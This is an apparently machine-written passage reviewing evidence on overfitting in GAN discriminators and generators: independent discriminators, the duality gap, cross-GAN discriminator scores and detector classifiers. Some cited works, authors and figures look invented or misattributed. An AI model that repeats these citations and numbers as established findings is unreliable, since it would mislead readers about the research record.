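The narrow discriminators of 2019 still count as underfitted in the sense that they were too small to keep up with a generator that could respond to them. A comparison between d_F and W does not capture this form of underfitting. On CIFAR-10, independent discriminators as narrow as the original gave scores broadly similar to those of the 64-channel ones, so even a narrow network could measure the flaws of a finished generator about as well as a wider one.

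### What "no overfitting" rests on

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the conclusion that the original discriminator did not overfit rests on its test score staying near zero at every width. A score that low can hardly fall as width increases, so the lack of a drop is weak evidence against overfitting. The comparison also uses only finished GANs. A wide discriminator could have overfit during training, with its test score reaching 0.2 early and then falling to near zero, and the final scores would look the same.

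The auxiliary discriminator generalised and the original did not, which is surprising because both trained on the same images. One possible explanation is that the generator keeps correcting the general flaws that the original detects, but can't correct for memorised training images except by copying them. Over 500,000 steps, memorised details may become the only differences that the original can keep using. The generator doesn't train against the auxiliary discriminator, so that discriminator can keep using general flaws and has less to gain from memorising. Nobody has tested this directly. A first test could track both discriminators' scores on training and held-out images throughout training.

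The conclusion about the generators has a different weakness. The independent discriminators generalised well, scoring training and test images about alike. A discriminator that can't distinguish two sets of 25,000 images also can't detect a generator copying one of them. It might learn to if copying were the easiest flaw to find, but checking this needs a control. Adlam and colleagues could have replaced the generator with one that draws at random from its own half of the training images. If the discriminator could be any 0/1 function, 25,000 draws would give a distance of about 0.37 from the generator's half, because the draws miss 37 percent of it, and 1 from the unseen half. If their independent discriminators gave nearly equal scores in this control, equal scores for the real GANs would be weak evidence against copying.

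Danihelka and colleagues found overfitting on CelebA, with generators built from invertible layers. They trained an independent discriminator on validation images, then applied it to the generator's training images and to test images. It scored the training images much lower than the test images, although it had trained on neither. One would expect this if the discriminator had learned to give low scores to generated images and those resembled the training set. Some of their generators also got gradually worse on the validation set, which matches the 2019 definition of generator overfitting.

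Their comparison may be more sensitive because it applies the same network to two sets of images. Adlam and colleagues compared two separately trained networks, and random differences between training runs can hide a small effect. The generators also differed (the largest of the earlier ones had 76 layers), so the two papers do not directly contradict each other.

An independent discriminator trained on validation images can itself overfit them, so *Variational Approaches for Auto-Encoding Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) monitors the difference between the discriminator's training and test performance.

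### What the experiment left fixed

Adlam and colleagues used the same generator architecture throughout their 2019 experiment. They made the generator large relative to the discriminator by shrinking the discriminator, so the results cannot show the effect of enlarging the generator while the discriminator stays fixed. In *Understanding Overparameterization in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), Balaji, Sajedi and colleagues widened both networks together on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. FID improved on both training and test images, and the gap between the two scores stayed small. This agrees with the 2019 result, but it does not separate the effect of the generator's width from the discriminator's, and a generator can also improve its FID by copying training images.

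The choice of loss may matter too. The 2019 GANs applied a softplus, a smooth version of max(0, t), to the score difference of a whole batch. Once a discriminator separates the two kinds of images by a wide margin, this loss is nearly flat, so its gradient does little to widen the margin further. The Wasserstein loss does not flatten out. BigGAN's hinge loss does, but it applies to each image separately, so every training image has to clear the margin, and BigGAN's discriminator memorised nearly all of them.

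The experiment's most important limitation is that it used only datasets of 25,000 images or more, the range where overfitting is least likely. In 2017, Gulrajani and colleagues trained large Wasserstein GANs on 1,000 handwritten digits. With a gradient penalty, the discriminator's score on training images gradually rose while its score on validation images fell, as the 2019 definition of discriminator overfitting requires. The generator was also changing, but that cannot widen the gap between the two scores.

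Generator overfitting is harder to detect, even on very small datasets. *The Null Is the Hard Part* tested small GANs trained on between 50 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. One statistic, which compares how much the generated images overlap with training images and with held-out images, detected overfitting at 50 images (p = 0.010) and in one of two runs at 200 (p = 0.015, against 0.275 in the other), but not at 500, 1,000 or 50,000. Most of that statistic's detections for GANs and VAEs disappeared when the held-out images came from unused parts of the training collection instead of the official test set.

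### Cheaper substitutes for a new discriminator

Training a new discriminator for every generator is expensive. Müller, Klein and Weinmann (2019), in *Orthogonal Wasserstein GANs*, avoided the cost by exchanging opponents between GANs that they had already trained. They apply the discriminator of GAN i to unseen real images and to the output of generator j:

W_ij = E_{x∼P_r}[f_i(x)] − E_{z∼p(z)}[f_i(G_j(z))]

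They compare this with Ŵ_i, the same discriminator's score on its training data, by computing the relative change (W_ij − Ŵ_i)/|Ŵ_i|. Dividing by |Ŵ_i| removes differences in scale between discriminators with different Lipschitz constants. A positive value is meant to show that the discriminator separates the new data better than its training data, and a negative value that it does worse. A discriminator's overall score is the sum of its values. (The printed formula sums over discriminators instead, which would give a score for a generator.) Their own method scored 1.17 on CIFAR-10, and the next best, a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, scored 0.83.

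This score mixes the discriminator's ability with the quality of its opponents. Suppose a discriminator scores 2.0 in training and 1.5 on unseen images with its own generator, a relative change of −0.25. If another GAN in the comparison produces static and the discriminator scores 10 against it, that pairing adds +4, and the total of 3.75 looks like excellent generalisation. The division is also unstable when the training score is near zero, as it was for the narrow original discriminators of 2019. A change from 0.01 to 0.05 would also count as +4.

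Pairing each discriminator with its own generator avoids the problem of unequal opponents and is the closest equivalent to the training-against-test comparison of Adlam and colleagues. With this pairing, Müller and colleagues report +0.46 for their method. A discriminator normally scores its training images at least as high as unseen ones, so one would expect zero or less. Sampling noise or a difference in when they took the two measurements could explain the result.

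Grnarova and colleagues save time by copying the current discriminator and training the copy further against the frozen generator. They use separate sets of images to train the GAN, find the stronger discriminator and measure its score. The resulting measures correlated strongly with FID. However, *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) reports that the current weights can act as an attractor, so the copy may never find a better discriminator. The estimate then can't clearly distinguish convergence from stable mode collapse. An independent discriminator with new random weights avoids this problem but needs a full training run.

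A new discriminator can also be too accurate to rank generators. Pathak and Dufour's new ResNet-50 classifiers detected 99.3 percent of images from StyleGAN2 generators they had not trained on. They detected only 2.8 percent of images from new generators that had learned to fool them, but classifiers trained afresh on the new generators detected 99.6 percent. The old and new generators had nearly the same FID, 36.98 and 36.62. The first classifiers would therefore rate the new generators far above the old ones, while the newer classifiers would rate them far below, since they detected almost none of the old generators' images. Training classifiers afresh for each set of generators is fairer, but their accuracy was then above 99 percent on both sets, too high to rank them. The independent discriminators of 2019 gave graded scores partly because spectral normalisation limited how sharply they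 could separate the images.
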